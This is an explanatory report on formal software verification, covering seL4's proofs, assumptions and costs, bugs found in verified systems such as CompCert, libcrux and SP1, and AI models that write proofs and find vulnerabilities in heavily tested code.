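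seL4 is the best-known kernel with a full proof. It is a microkernel, which means that its designers kept only the essentials in the privileged part and run device drivers and file systems as ordinary programs. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly when Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, described its proof. They worked mainly at NICTA, an Australian research centre, and the University of New South Wales. The seL4 Foundation dates the end of the proof to 29 July 2009, when the team removed the last "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in the proof assistant Isabelle.

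A program on seL4 needs a capability for almost everything it does. A capability is a token that gives its holder certain rights over one object, such as a block of memory or a message channel. The kernel stores capabilities itself so that programs cannot forge them.

### From specification to C code

The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. The scheduler, which chooses the next thread to run, shows how they differ:

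| Layer | How it describes the scheduler |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread |
| Executable design | Search the queues from highest priority to lowest and take the first ready thread |
| C code | Do the same search with pointers, arrays and packed bits |

A refinement proof shows that a lower layer never does anything the layer above forbids. It uses a relation that pairs each state of the lower layer with a matching state of the upper one. Suppose state s of the C code matches state σ of the design, and the code moves from s to s′. The team has to show that the design could move from σ to some state σ′ that matches s′. If this holds for every possible step, and the code and design start in matching states, then every state the code reaches matches one the design could reach. The team proved that the design refines the specification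 and that the C code refines the design, so the C code refines the specification.

The model allows ordinary programs to do anything with the memory they can access, so the proof covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. Among other things, it implies that no system call can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or overflow a buffer.

Most of the work went into invariants, facts that must hold before and after every kernel operation. One group of them concerns the reuse of memory. Before the kernel reuses a block, it has to be sure that nothing still refers to the old contents. Searching the whole memory would be too slow, so seL4 records which capability came from which in a tree, and checks only whether the block's own capability has any children there. In simplified form, the argument that this is enough runs as follows:

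1. If an object in the block still refers to other objects, a capability to it exists somewhere.
2. Any capability to an object in the block descends from the block's capability.
3. The block's capability has no children, so no capability to anything in the block exists, and no object there refers to others.
4. References in seL4 can always be traced back from the other end, so nothing outside the block refers to those objects either.

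Each of these facts needs its own proof, and every other operation in the kernel must preserve them. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants.

The seL4 team also designed the kernel to keep the proof manageable. The verified version runs on one processor core and accepts interrupts only at a few chosen points. The programmers avoided some features of C, such as `goto`. The kernel was still fast. Sending a message took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a rival kernel's hand-written assembly, although the team verified this optimised code path only later.

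### Integrity and confidentiality

A kernel can follow its specification and still be insecure if the specification is flawed. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) therefore also reports proofs of two security properties, integrity (a program cannot change data without authorisation) and confidentiality (a program cannot learn information without authorisation).

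Proving integrity took only 7.4 person-months. Refinement preserves properties of this kind, so the team could prove integrity for the simple abstract specification, and it then also held for the C code. They estimated that proving it directly for the code would have taken about ten times as much work.

Refinement does not always preserve confidentiality. Suppose the specification lets the scheduler pick any ready thread, and the C code picks thread A when a secret bit is 0 and thread B when it is 1. The code conforms to the specification, but anyone who sees which thread ran learns the bit. To remove such choices, the team had to rewrite the specification, update the earlier proofs and change the scheduler. This work and the confidentiality proofs took 40.7 person-months in total.

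The work uncovered many ways for information to leak between programs, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. Except for leaks involving the scheduler, the team dealt with these by stating how a system must be configured to prevent them. The confidentiality proof also required that devices could not access memory directly and that the kernel could not deliver their interrupts to programs (NICTA, 2013).

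### What the proof assumes on one board

June Andronick, a leader of the proof work, warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean* that downloading seL4 does not necessarily give people a verified kernel. The proofs apply to particular combinations of processor and settings. In the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, the Sabre Lite, a development board with a 32-bit ARM processor, has the longest list of proved properties. Its proofs cover the specification, both security properties, the initial set-up of the programs that run on the kernel, and the compiled machine code. An automatic tool compares the machine code with the C, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

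The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what remains:

| Part | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines leave the kernel in a correct starting state |
| Hardware | The processor behaves as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Caches and address translation | The assembly code manages them correctly |
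| The kernel's own memory accesses | The team identified by hand all the conditions that keep them consistent |
| Devices with direct memory access | They are absent, or do not overwrite the kernel |
| Timing (confidentiality only) | Programs learn nothing from how long operations take |

The assumption about devices matters in practice because many network cards and disk controllers write to memory without going through the processor. Some computers have a hardware unit that can restrict these devices, but none of the verified configurations accounts for it. System builders must therefore either verify the devices' drivers or do without the devices.

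Other versions have fewer proofs. The Intel version has a proof that it follows its specification, but no proof of either security property. In 2026 the seL4 Foundation announced that Proofcraft, a company that works on the proofs, had completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit ARM processors. Versions that use several processor cores at once remain unverified.

### Timing leaks and Spectre

The Foundation acknowledges that the assumption about timing is false. Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, explains one reason. Two programs that are not allowed to communicate can still share the processor's cache. When one program reads its own memory, it can push the other's data out of the cache. The other program can then time its own reads and infer from the slow ones which part of memory the first program used. If the part used depended on a secret,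 such as a key, this reveals something about the secret.

The Spectre attack, published in January 2018, made such leaks far more dangerous. To save time, processors guess which branch a program will take and run ahead. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results but leaves traces in the cache. An attacker can provoke wrong guesses that make a victim program read a secret and then touch a part of the cache that depends on it. The attacker can then recover the secret by timing memory accesses.

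seL4's confidentiality theorem is still valid, because it concerns a model without caches or clocks. Rechecking the proof could not have exposed the problem. The team had excluded timing channels explicitly in 2013, so the general gap was known almost five years before Spectre, but few people realised how much an attacker could get through it. Researchers are now working on time protection, in which the kernel divides some of the shared hardware between programs and resets the rest when it switches from one to another. As of June 2026, Sison was still describing obstacles to proving that seL4 does this correctly.

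### The bugs that testing had missed

Student projects and work on an Intel version had exposed 16 defects in the C code before its proof began in earnest. The proof then exposed another 144. For example, the code compared the value from the interrupt controller with zero, although the controller returns 255 when there is no interrupt. Many of the other defects were typing errors or misreadings of the design. These mistakes were simple, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

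The proof of the layer above had already led to about 500 changes to the specification and the design, roughly half of which corrected bugs. The bugs included missing checks on data from users, the same kind of mistake as Heartbleed. By the time the team reached the C code, no deep errors in the algorithms remained.

People using and adapting the kernel found the 16 bugs, and nobody ran a long fuzzing campaign on it first. A good fuzzer might have found many of the 144 bugs found during the proof, so the two figures are not a comparison between proof and the best available testing.

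Later experience is better evidence of the proof's value. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, more than 15 years of testing and use have revealed no case of verified code departing from its specification. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the verified configurations, including boot code, and other defects in unverified versions of the kernel. The Foundation has an interest in this record because it promotes seL4, but the code and proofs are public, so anyone who found a counterexample could publish it.

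### What the proof cost

Klein and colleagues' 2014 figures for the original project, in years of one person's work, are:

| Task | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Building proof tools and reusable libraries | 9 |
| Writing the formal specifications | 0.5 |
| Proving that the design follows the specification | 8 |
| Proving that the C code follows the design | 3 |
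| Total | 22.7 |

The proof came to about 200,000 lines. Printed out, it would make a stack of paper half a metre high, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. By 2014 the proofs and specifications together had reached 480,000 lines.

The total works out at $362 per line of C. Klein and colleagues compared this with the Common Criteria, an international standard under which independent laboratories evaluate the security of products. It has seven evaluation assurance levels, each of which includes most of what the levels below require:

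| Level | Official title | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Evaluators test the product against its documentation |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | The developer supplies a basic design and test results |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Tests are more complete, and the developer controls the development environment |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Evaluators examine a detailed design and source code |
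| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | The design uses a notation with defined meanings |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | The developer supplies a formal model of the security policy |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | The developer proves that a high-level design matches a formal specification |

An Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) describes how thoroughly evaluators checked the developer's security claims, and a product with narrow claims can reach a high level. Even EAL7 does not require a proof that links the code to the design. The isolation proof for INTEGRITY-178B, a commercial kernel evaluated at EAL6 with some additions, covered a hand-written model. A careful informal argument connected that model to the code, so the code could contain errors that the proof did not rule out.

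Klein and colleagues cite an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for EAL6, or about $8.7 million for a kernel of seL4's size. seL4 cost about $3.1 million. (Their 2009 paper gave $10,000 per line and $87 million, which some later accounts repeat, but the 2014 paper corrects these figures as a typing error.) The comparison favours proof, but it sets one project's reported cost against a rule of thumb. The cost of an evaluation also covers work that the proof does not replace, such as independent attempts to break in and checks on how the product reaches its customers.

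The team also compared the effort of developing seL4 with that of ordinary software. The first kernel took almost six times the effort that a standard cost model predicts for a kernel of this size with no special assurance. The team forecast that a second kernel, built with the tools they already had, would take eight person-years, twice the model's prediction. microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on the blog of seL4 researcher Gernot Heiser, expresses the hope that better tools would close the gap.

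Larger programs may take disproportionately more effort to verify. Donaldson cites a study of seL4 and other large proofs which suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement being proved. If so, a statement ten times as long needs a proof a hundred times as long.

### Professional attackers against seL4

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this approach on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. Engineers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. A red team of professional attackers had taken over the original quadcopter with little difficulty.

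In the summer of 2015, the red team had six weeks to attack the rebuilt helicopter. They had the source code and started with control of the section of the onboard computer that handled non-critical work such as the camera. seL4 separated this section from the rest. The attackers failed to get out of it or to disrupt the flight controls.

This test was demanding, and it covered things that the kernel's proof leaves out, such as how the engineers had configured the system and divided it into parts. It is good evidence that an attacker who takes over one part of such a system cannot easily take over the rest. In an ordinary design, one kernel flaw exposes the whole system, so an attacker who controlled the camera software might have needed only one such flaw to control the aircraft.

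But a team that needed half a year on average to find a way out, and was equally likely to succeed in any week, would still fail in six weeks about 79% of the time. The attackers could also use only the methods they knew, and the Spectre attacks became public more than two years later. The result cannot be credited to the kernel's proof alone, because the HACMS engineers had also rewritten other software with languages and tools that prevent memory errors. DARPA would have needed to test the same design on an unproved microkernel to separate the two effects.

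### De Millo, Lipton and Perlis on changing programs

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that verification would never work for real software. They wrote that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, discuss it and use the result, and that nobody would do this for proofs about programs, which are long and dull. Proof assistants have largely answered this objection by checking every step mechanically. People still have to read the specification, but seL4's is about a third as long as the C code when both are written in Isabelle's notation.

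Their second objection was that programs keep changing. Donaldson quotes their verdict that "the discontinuous nature of programming sounds the death knell for verification". They could imagine a fanatic spending two or three years proving an important program that never changed, but saw no reason why a modified version should be easier to verify than the first.

The seL4 team recorded what several changes cost them:

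| Change | Writing the code | Updating the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About a day | 2–3 days |
| New system call that combines existing ones | A day | About a week or less |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities, which let a program answer a message once | Under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

The strongest reading of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's argument is wrong. The third change altered 12% of the existing design and added another 37%, but updating the proof took only about 32% of the effort already spent on verification. By 2014, the team had kept the proof up to date for almost a decade, with a system that rechecks it after every change to the code. Proof also removes one common reason for changing a program, because verified code no longer needs fixes for implementation bugs.

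A small change to seL4 can require a lot of proof work, because the effort depends much more on how many invariants the change affects than on how many lines it touches. Adding reply capabilities took 17% as much effort as the original proof. The kernel creates and deletes these capabilities while it is passing messages, which broke assumptions about capabilities that the rest of the proof relied on. Some conditions the team then tried to prove were false, so they had to revise invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

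This also affects which changes developers make. They test changes in a separate copy of the kernel and move them into the main version only after talking to the proof team. Some improvements wait for years. A variant called MCS gives real-time programs better control over processor time, and the Foundation intends to make it the default once it is verified. Its proof covers about 500 C functions and was still unfinished in 2026. The seL4 Foundation's *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation* reports that a member's donation paid for one stage and that the Foundation was looking for money to finish the rest. Until the proof is complete, users who need MCS have to run a kernel that isn't fully verified.

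### Using AI to maintain proofs

AI models could greatly reduce the work of making these updates, since Isabelle rejects any wrong step the models suggest. Proofs can need repair even when the program stays the same. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a proof about memory operations that the latest version of its prover no longer accepted. Ochem, an executive at the toolmaker AdaCore, expected the repair to take him several days and gave the job to an AI agent.

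*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that a fairly small model proved 51.67% of 660 of seL4's own theorems, compared with 27.06% for earlier work. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a system in which a model suggests one proof step at a time. Isabelle tries each step, and other tools repair rejected steps, discard dead ends and try to prove whatever remains. The paper reports that the system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in an seL4 benchmark. Two general-purpose models from late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, failed on an example from the kernel because they misused one of Isabelle's proof commands, but newer models have since replaced both.

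These success rates probably overstate how much of the maintenance work AI could do. They count theorems rather than effort, and the unproved theorems may include the hardest ones. seL4's proofs have also been public for years, so a model may have seen some of the answers in training. Most importantly, the benchmark supplies statements that are known to be true. Much of the work on reply capabilities involved discovering that old statements were false and finding new ones that held for the whole kernel.

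## Bugs found in software that had been proved correct

Researchers have looked for bugs in several verified programs other than seL4 and found dozens. None of the bugs described below contradicted a proved theorem, but many could still have harmed users.

### Random C programs against CompCert

A faulty compiler can break a correct program. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe Csmith, a tool that tests C compilers with random programs. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

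Most random C programs would be useless as tests. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as following a null pointer, after which a compiler may do anything. It lists another 52 kinds of behaviour for which the compiler may choose among several results. Two correct compilers can therefore disagree about the same program. Csmith has to generate programs with only one possible meaning, and it does this piece by piece:

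1. It picks a kind of statement or expression at random, and picks again if C does not allow that kind at this point.
2. It chooses the variables and functions that the new piece needs, or creates them.
3. It works out which memory each pointer may now refer to, and which variables the piece reads or changes.
4. If the piece could make the program's meaning uncertain, Csmith discards it and tries again.
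5. At the end, it adds code that prints a checksum, a single number calculated from the program's global variables.

Csmith also adds checks that run with the program, for example to prevent arithmetic overflow. Testers then compile the program with several compilers, run each compiled version and compare the checksums. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and a majority vote suggests which. The vote would fail if most of the compilers made the same mistake, as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment often did. Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer. They suggest this is because compilers represent programs internally in very different ways.

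Csmith found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used free compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Csmith's random programs reached little compiler code that the existing test suites didn't already reach, yet they exposed bugs that those suites had missed.

In one experiment, the team compiled a million random programs with 21 versions of GCC and LLVM, each at five optimisation settings. This took 20 four-core machines about a week and a half, or roughly 2.3 years on a single core. The team used about six years of processor time testing CompCert alone.

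CompCert's proof did not cover all of the compiler. Csmith found six bugs that produced wrong code in the unproved front end, which prepares the source code for the proved stages. One test function checked whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that was either 0 or 1. It should always have returned 1, but the version CompCert compiled returned 0. Two more bugs arose because the specification's model of the PowerPC processor omitted the size limit on a number inside one instruction, so the compiler could produce numbers too large to fit. This did no harm because the next tool in the chain rejected the instruction.

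Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's proved optimiser, although it had found bugs in the optimiser of every other compiler it tested. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only one of these compilers in which Csmith could find no wrong-code bugs. By then, its main developer had extended the proof to some of the code where the earlier bugs had been.

Csmith did not generate floating-point arithmetic, text strings or recursive functions, so the six years of testing did not test how CompCert handles them. CompCert also optimises less than GCC or LLVM, which leaves less room for error, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since Csmith found 11 wrong-code bugs in GCC and LLVM even with optimisation switched off. The commercial compilers all failed within a few hours. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the proof removed a kind of bug that ordinary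 development leaves behind.

### Three verified distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several computers that exchange messages and keep copies of the same data. The protocols for this are hard to implement because computers can crash and messages can arrive late, twice or never.

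The researchers read the code, fuzzed the network and file system, and checked for bugs already known from unverified systems. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code that connects the system to the network and disk | 11 | A client could hide extra commands inside a request to Verdi |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tools could report an incorrect program as verified |
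| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's did not guarantee that a repeated request takes effect only once |

Chapar's servers sent each other updates by a method that can lose or repeat messages, but their algorithm assumed a reliable network. Suppose client A stores "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request". Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under a second key. If the network delivers A's first update again, a server applies it and restores "NA" under the first key. Client C can then read "NA" and "Reply" together, so C sees a reply to a request that seems never to have existed. Chapar's proof was meant to rule this out, but it held only for a reliable network.

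In more than eight months of searching, the researchers found no bugs in the proved protocols themselves, while mature unverified systems had many protocol bugs. Three prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers may have missed some bugs, but they had looked specifically for protocol errors.

The code and specifications at fault were typically only a few hundred lines long, so testing them thoroughly takes much less work than testing a whole system. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests, called PK, that focuses on these parts and detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They designed PK after finding the bugs, though, so it might do worse on a new system.

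### A compression library verified in Lean

zlib is a widely used library for compressing data. Ten AI agents recently wrote a version called lean-zip in Lean, which is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems covers any data smaller than a gigabyte. If lean-zip compresses the data and then decompresses the result, it returns the original.

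kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library in 2026. The blogger gave the code to an agent running Anthropic's model Claude, after removing the theorems and documentation in case the agent gave up on code that it knew to be proved. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with memory checkers, and wrote 48 test files based on known attacks on zlib. In about 106 million runs, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

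The part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives had no theorems proved about it, and it contained a bug that could crash the program. A ZIP file states how large its compressed contents are, and lean-zip used that figure without checking it. If a 156-byte file gave a size of several exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), the program would run out of memory trying to make room. Heartbleed also resulted from code that relied on a length an attacker could choose.

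The fuzzers also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped round to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and copied the file's contents past the end of them. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 released by then, and a fix was awaiting approval. The theorem remained true because it is about lean-zip's definitions in Lean, not the C++ code that runs them.

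The clean result for lean-zip's own code is better evidence for Lean's memory safety than for the theorem. Lean prevents most memory errors even in code with no proofs, and memory checkers do not detect incorrect decompression. The round-trip theorem also covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, but an attacker would send other files.

### The dispute over libcrux

libcrux is a library of encryption code from Cryspen, a company that specialises in verified cryptography. Cryspen has proved parts of it with F*, a language and proof tool. In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux could produce different keys and signatures from the same starting value, depending on the computer. On ARM processors that lacked a certain instruction, the library used substitute code that passed the wrong arguments and corrupted the results. Cryspen had not proved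 the substitute code.

Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) then reported four more defects in Cryspen's libraries. Symbolic Software also sells security services, so neither company is neutral. One defect was in hpke-rs, a message encryption library that numbered messages with a 32-bit counter, which went back to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. Reusing a number with the same key can let an eavesdropper recover messages.

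An attempt to prove that hpke-rs never repeats a number would have failed at the counter's overflow. Symbolic Software therefore underrates proof in this case when it writes that formal verification is not designed to catch defects like these four.

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He explains that Cryspen's guarantees cover only the verified modules and that libcrux is an early release with many unproved parts. He acknowledges two recent bugs, both in unproved code, and says nobody had yet found one in the verified code. He reports a similar pattern in HACL*, an older library he worked on, which has 245,000 lines of proved source code. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, but more often users found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unproved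 C that come with it.

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) answered with three errors in libcrux's specification and proofs for ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys:

- **Rounding.** ML-KEM compresses numbers to d bits and later expands them. To expand x, the standard calculates (3329x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d and rounds down. libcrux's specification added 1,664 instead of 2^(d−1). For d = 1 and x = 0, the standard gives 0 and the specification gave 832.
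- **A missing conversion.** ML-KEM converts some lists of numbers into another form to multiply them faster. The specification of encryption added a converted list to unconverted ones, which gives a meaningless result.
- **A false lemma.** An intermediate statement in a proof claimed that certain values fit in one bit, although they range from 0 to 4,095.

(Symbolic Software says the rounding error gives a wrong result for every input at all five values of d that it lists. For d = 11, it actually affects only 640 of the 2,048 inputs.)

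These errors did not affect users directly. By Symbolic Software's own account, the Rust code rounded and converted correctly, and the lemma was a false statement about working code. The errors survived because nobody had checked the relevant proofs. F* lets users "admit" a statement, or accept it without proof, much like "sorry" in Isabelle. libcrux's build files admitted these modules, in one case because the module was slow to check. Symbolic Software found no automatic process in the project that ever turned the slow checks on. Yet Cryspen's documentation listed the modules as fully verified.

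Bhargavan wrote that every change must pass verification again before it is merged into the code. This is compatible with Symbolic Software's account only if "verification" includes runs that skip the admitted proofs. His post predates the three findings, so it does not address them.

Anyone who had tried to finish the proofs would have discovered the errors in the specification. The code followed the standard and the specification differed from it, so no valid proof could have shown that the code matched the specification. Symbolic Software is therefore mistaken in adding that even finished proofs would only have shown that the code matched the wrong specification.

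Despite the tone of the exchange, both companies accept that libcrux is only partly verified, that the substitute code was wrong and unproved, and that verified libraries still need testing and review. They disagree about whether Cryspen described its work accurately. Symbolic Software also accuses Cryspen of playing down the bugs and blocking its account, and Bhargavan's post doesn't respond to those charges. The dispute over the proofs is easier to settle because the build files are public. If Symbolic Software has read them correctly, the documentation was wrong to list these modules as verified, and Bhargavan could say that the verified code had no known bugs only because the modules did not count as verified.

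### Counting finished proofs

A similar problem affected SP1 Hypercube, a system from the company Succinct Labs. SP1 runs a program and produces short mathematical evidence of the result, so that other people can check it without running the program again. In October 2025 Succinct and the security firm Nethermind announced that they had verified SP1's handling of 62 processor instructions in Lean. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, published by the Ethereum Foundation, counts 51 with complete and correct proofs. The other 11 had these problems:

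| Problem | Instructions |
|---|---|
| The proof depended on an unfinished step | 6 |
| Nobody had written a theorem | 3 |
| The theorem's assumptions contradicted each other | 1 |
| The theorem's assumptions excluded some valid inputs | 1 |

Four of the six unfinished proofs also had the wrong specification. These proofs were for instructions that load two or four bytes from memory, but the specification described loading one byte.

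The contradiction came from a copying mistake, which made a theorem assume that the same value was both 0 and 1. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so Lean correctly accepted a proof that established nothing about the instruction. SP1 handled this instruction correctly, and a proper proof was easy to write.

The theorem that excluded valid inputs missed a real bug. One instruction jumps to a calculated address, and the processor standard requires clearing the address's last bit first. SP1 did not do this, so some valid programs crashed it. The theorem covered only addresses that were multiples of four, where clearing the last bit changes nothing. The standard's official tests exposed the bug, and Succinct fixed it in its next release. Another researcher then had an AI model list each theorem's assumptions and judge whether they were reasonable, which uncovered the contradiction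 and the wrong specifications.

### Four causes and how to catch them

The failures in these projects have four main causes, and each calls for a different check:

| Cause | Examples | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong specification | CompCert's PowerPC model, IronFleet's repeated requests, libcrux's rounding | Run the specification on the standard's published examples, and prove simple facts about it |
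| Unproved code at the boundary | CompCert's front end, Verdi's and Chapar's network code, lean-zip's archive reader, libcrux's substitute code | Fuzz it, simulate network and disk faults, and test on every supported platform |
| Unfinished or empty proof | libcrux's admitted modules, SP1's load instructions, SP1's contradictory assumptions | List every unproved step automatically, and find one real case that satisfies all the assumptions |
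| Faulty tool or runtime | IronFleet's verification tools, Lean's runtime | Give the tool programs that it should reject, and fuzz the runtime with a memory checker |

Checks for unfinished and empty proofs take the least effort. A script can search for words such as "admit" and "sorry" and block a release that contains them. Testing the SP1 theorem on one ordinary example would have exposed the contradiction, because no example could satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

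Wrong specifications are harder to catch. Finishing the proof can expose one if the code is right, as it was in libcrux, but not if the code contains the same mistake. At Amazon, both the code and the specification omitted milliseconds. Published examples help only for behaviour that somebody has already described. They would not have revealed Spectre, because seL4's model left out timing.

### Whether bugs in proof tools matter

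Researchers have found many bugs in the tools that check programs. One team at a computer science seminar in Germany in June 2025 had found seven bugs in major commercial tools for checking hardware designs. Each bug made a tool accept two designs as equivalent when they were not. Another team had tested eight program analysers and found 16 faults that could make them miss real errors.

Participants debated whether it was worth fuzzing such tools to find obscure bugs before users run into them. Donaldson argued against this and Regehr, who had helped to create Csmith, argued for it. According to the seminar's report, by Christakis, Donaldson and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Program Analyzers and Verifiers*, the case against was that a bug in a verifier causes serious harm only if five things are true:

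1. The verifier has a bug.
2. The program it checks also has a bug.
3. The verifier's bug hides the program's bug.
4. Tests and reviews miss the program's bug too.
5. The program's bug causes a serious failure in use.

Suppose a verifier has a bug, and each of the other four conditions has a one in ten chance of holding for a given program. The chance of a serious failure in that program is then one in 10,000, so its developers would do better to spend their time on the specification or the libraries. But if 10,000 programs depend on the verifier, about one of them should fail seriously. One of the arguments for testing was that a single fault in a verifier can affect many users. The makers of a popular tool therefore have more reason to fuzz it than any single user does.

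Neither side in the report gives an example of a hidden bug that later did real harm. The projects in this section also support Donaldson's doubts, because most of their failures came from specifications, unproved code and unfinished proofs. But his argument is weaker in two situations.

Some proof tools, such as Dafny, also generate the code that runs. A bug in the code generator can break a correct program even when the second and third conditions hold. Donaldson calls these bugs "particularly insidious" because they escape both code review and verification.

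The five conditions also assume that bugs coincide by accident. A supplier paid to deliver a proof could deliberately look for a false statement that the checker accepts. Proof assistants such as Lean reduce this risk by leaving the final check to a small core program, and a second, independently written checker can repeat that check. Verifiers that depend on large automatic solvers usually require users to trust much more code.

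### Proof and the claims made for it

These cases count mainly against the claims made for proof, rather than against proof itself. No bug contradicted a finished theorem, but this is weak evidence for that view because people can always describe a bug as lying outside the proof. The comparisons with unproved compilers and distributed systems are stronger evidence.

The cases are evidence against the way projects choose what to prove. Developers tend to start with mathematical algorithms, which are easy to specify, and leave until later the code that reads files and network messages, which is usually the first code attackers reach. A library with most of its lines proved can therefore still be easy to attack, and its users are worse off if they test it less because it is called "verified".

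Gunton recommends that developers state which versions of the code and the standard a proof covers, rebuild the proof whenever the relevant code changes, and have somebody new review the work before they announce it. He prefers a few theorems about the whole system to many small ones, because readers can't easily tell what dozens of separate theorems establish together. A useful claim would also list the unproved modules and every admitted step, so that users know what they still need to test.

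## AI models that find bugs and write proofs

A company choosing between testing and proof has to estimate how easily attackers could find the flaws that testing misses, and how much a proof would cost. AI models changed both estimates in 2026. Anthropic used one to find old flaws in some of the world's most heavily tested programs, and Claude wrote machine-checked proofs about 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks.

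### Mythos Preview and heavily tested code

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that turned out to be very good at finding security flaws. The company initially gave access only to about 50 partner organisations, so that they could search their own software for flaws before attackers had similar models.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched open-source programs for vulnerabilities. Researchers put a program and its source code on a computer with no internet connection and asked Claude Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to test the guess. Many copies of the model worked at once, each on a different file, and a final copy discarded reports of trivial problems.

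A fuzzer gets information about a program by running it, whereas a model can use everything a human reviewer would. For example, Anthropic reports that it had earlier used Claude to look for bugs in Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files. Fuzzing and a first reading of the code found nothing. Claude then read the record of past changes, noticed a security fix, and found another place that needed the same fix.

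The oldest flaw that Mythos Preview had found by April was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security. It let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The code lacked a check that seemed unnecessary, because the harmful case required a number to be below one limit and also above a higher one, which is possible only when integers overflow.

The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000 in total. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could know in advance which run would succeed. The total cost is a better guide to what it takes to find such a flaw, though the search also produced several dozen other findings.

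FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video, had a 16-year-old flaw. Researchers have fuzzed FFmpeg so heavily that they have written whole papers about how to do it. But this flaw appeared only if one frame of video contained tens of thousands of slices. Ordinary videos use a handful, so random changes to them were very unlikely to trigger it. A person reading the code could notice that two counters had different size limits. The flaw was not critical, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit.

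Anthropic also tests its models on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service. Each model gets one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a fuzzer feeds data into a program. Researchers grade the worst crash from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of the program). Two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest grades, one at grade 3 and none higher. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest grades and a handful at grades 3 and 4, and it took complete control of ten fully patched programs.

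More than nine in ten of these attempts produced no crash, and a basic crash may do users little harm. But one attempt per entry point is a light search, and these projects had already been through the best continuous fuzzing available.

Mythos Preview also found a memory error in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. A virtual machine monitor is the program that separates cloud customers who share a computer. The error was in unsafe code, where the language does not guarantee memory safety. The model could not build a working attack from the error.

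Most of these examples are memory errors, partly because researchers can use the memory checker AddressSanitizer to confirm automatically that a reported error is real. Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real.

### Candidates, confirmed flaws and repairs

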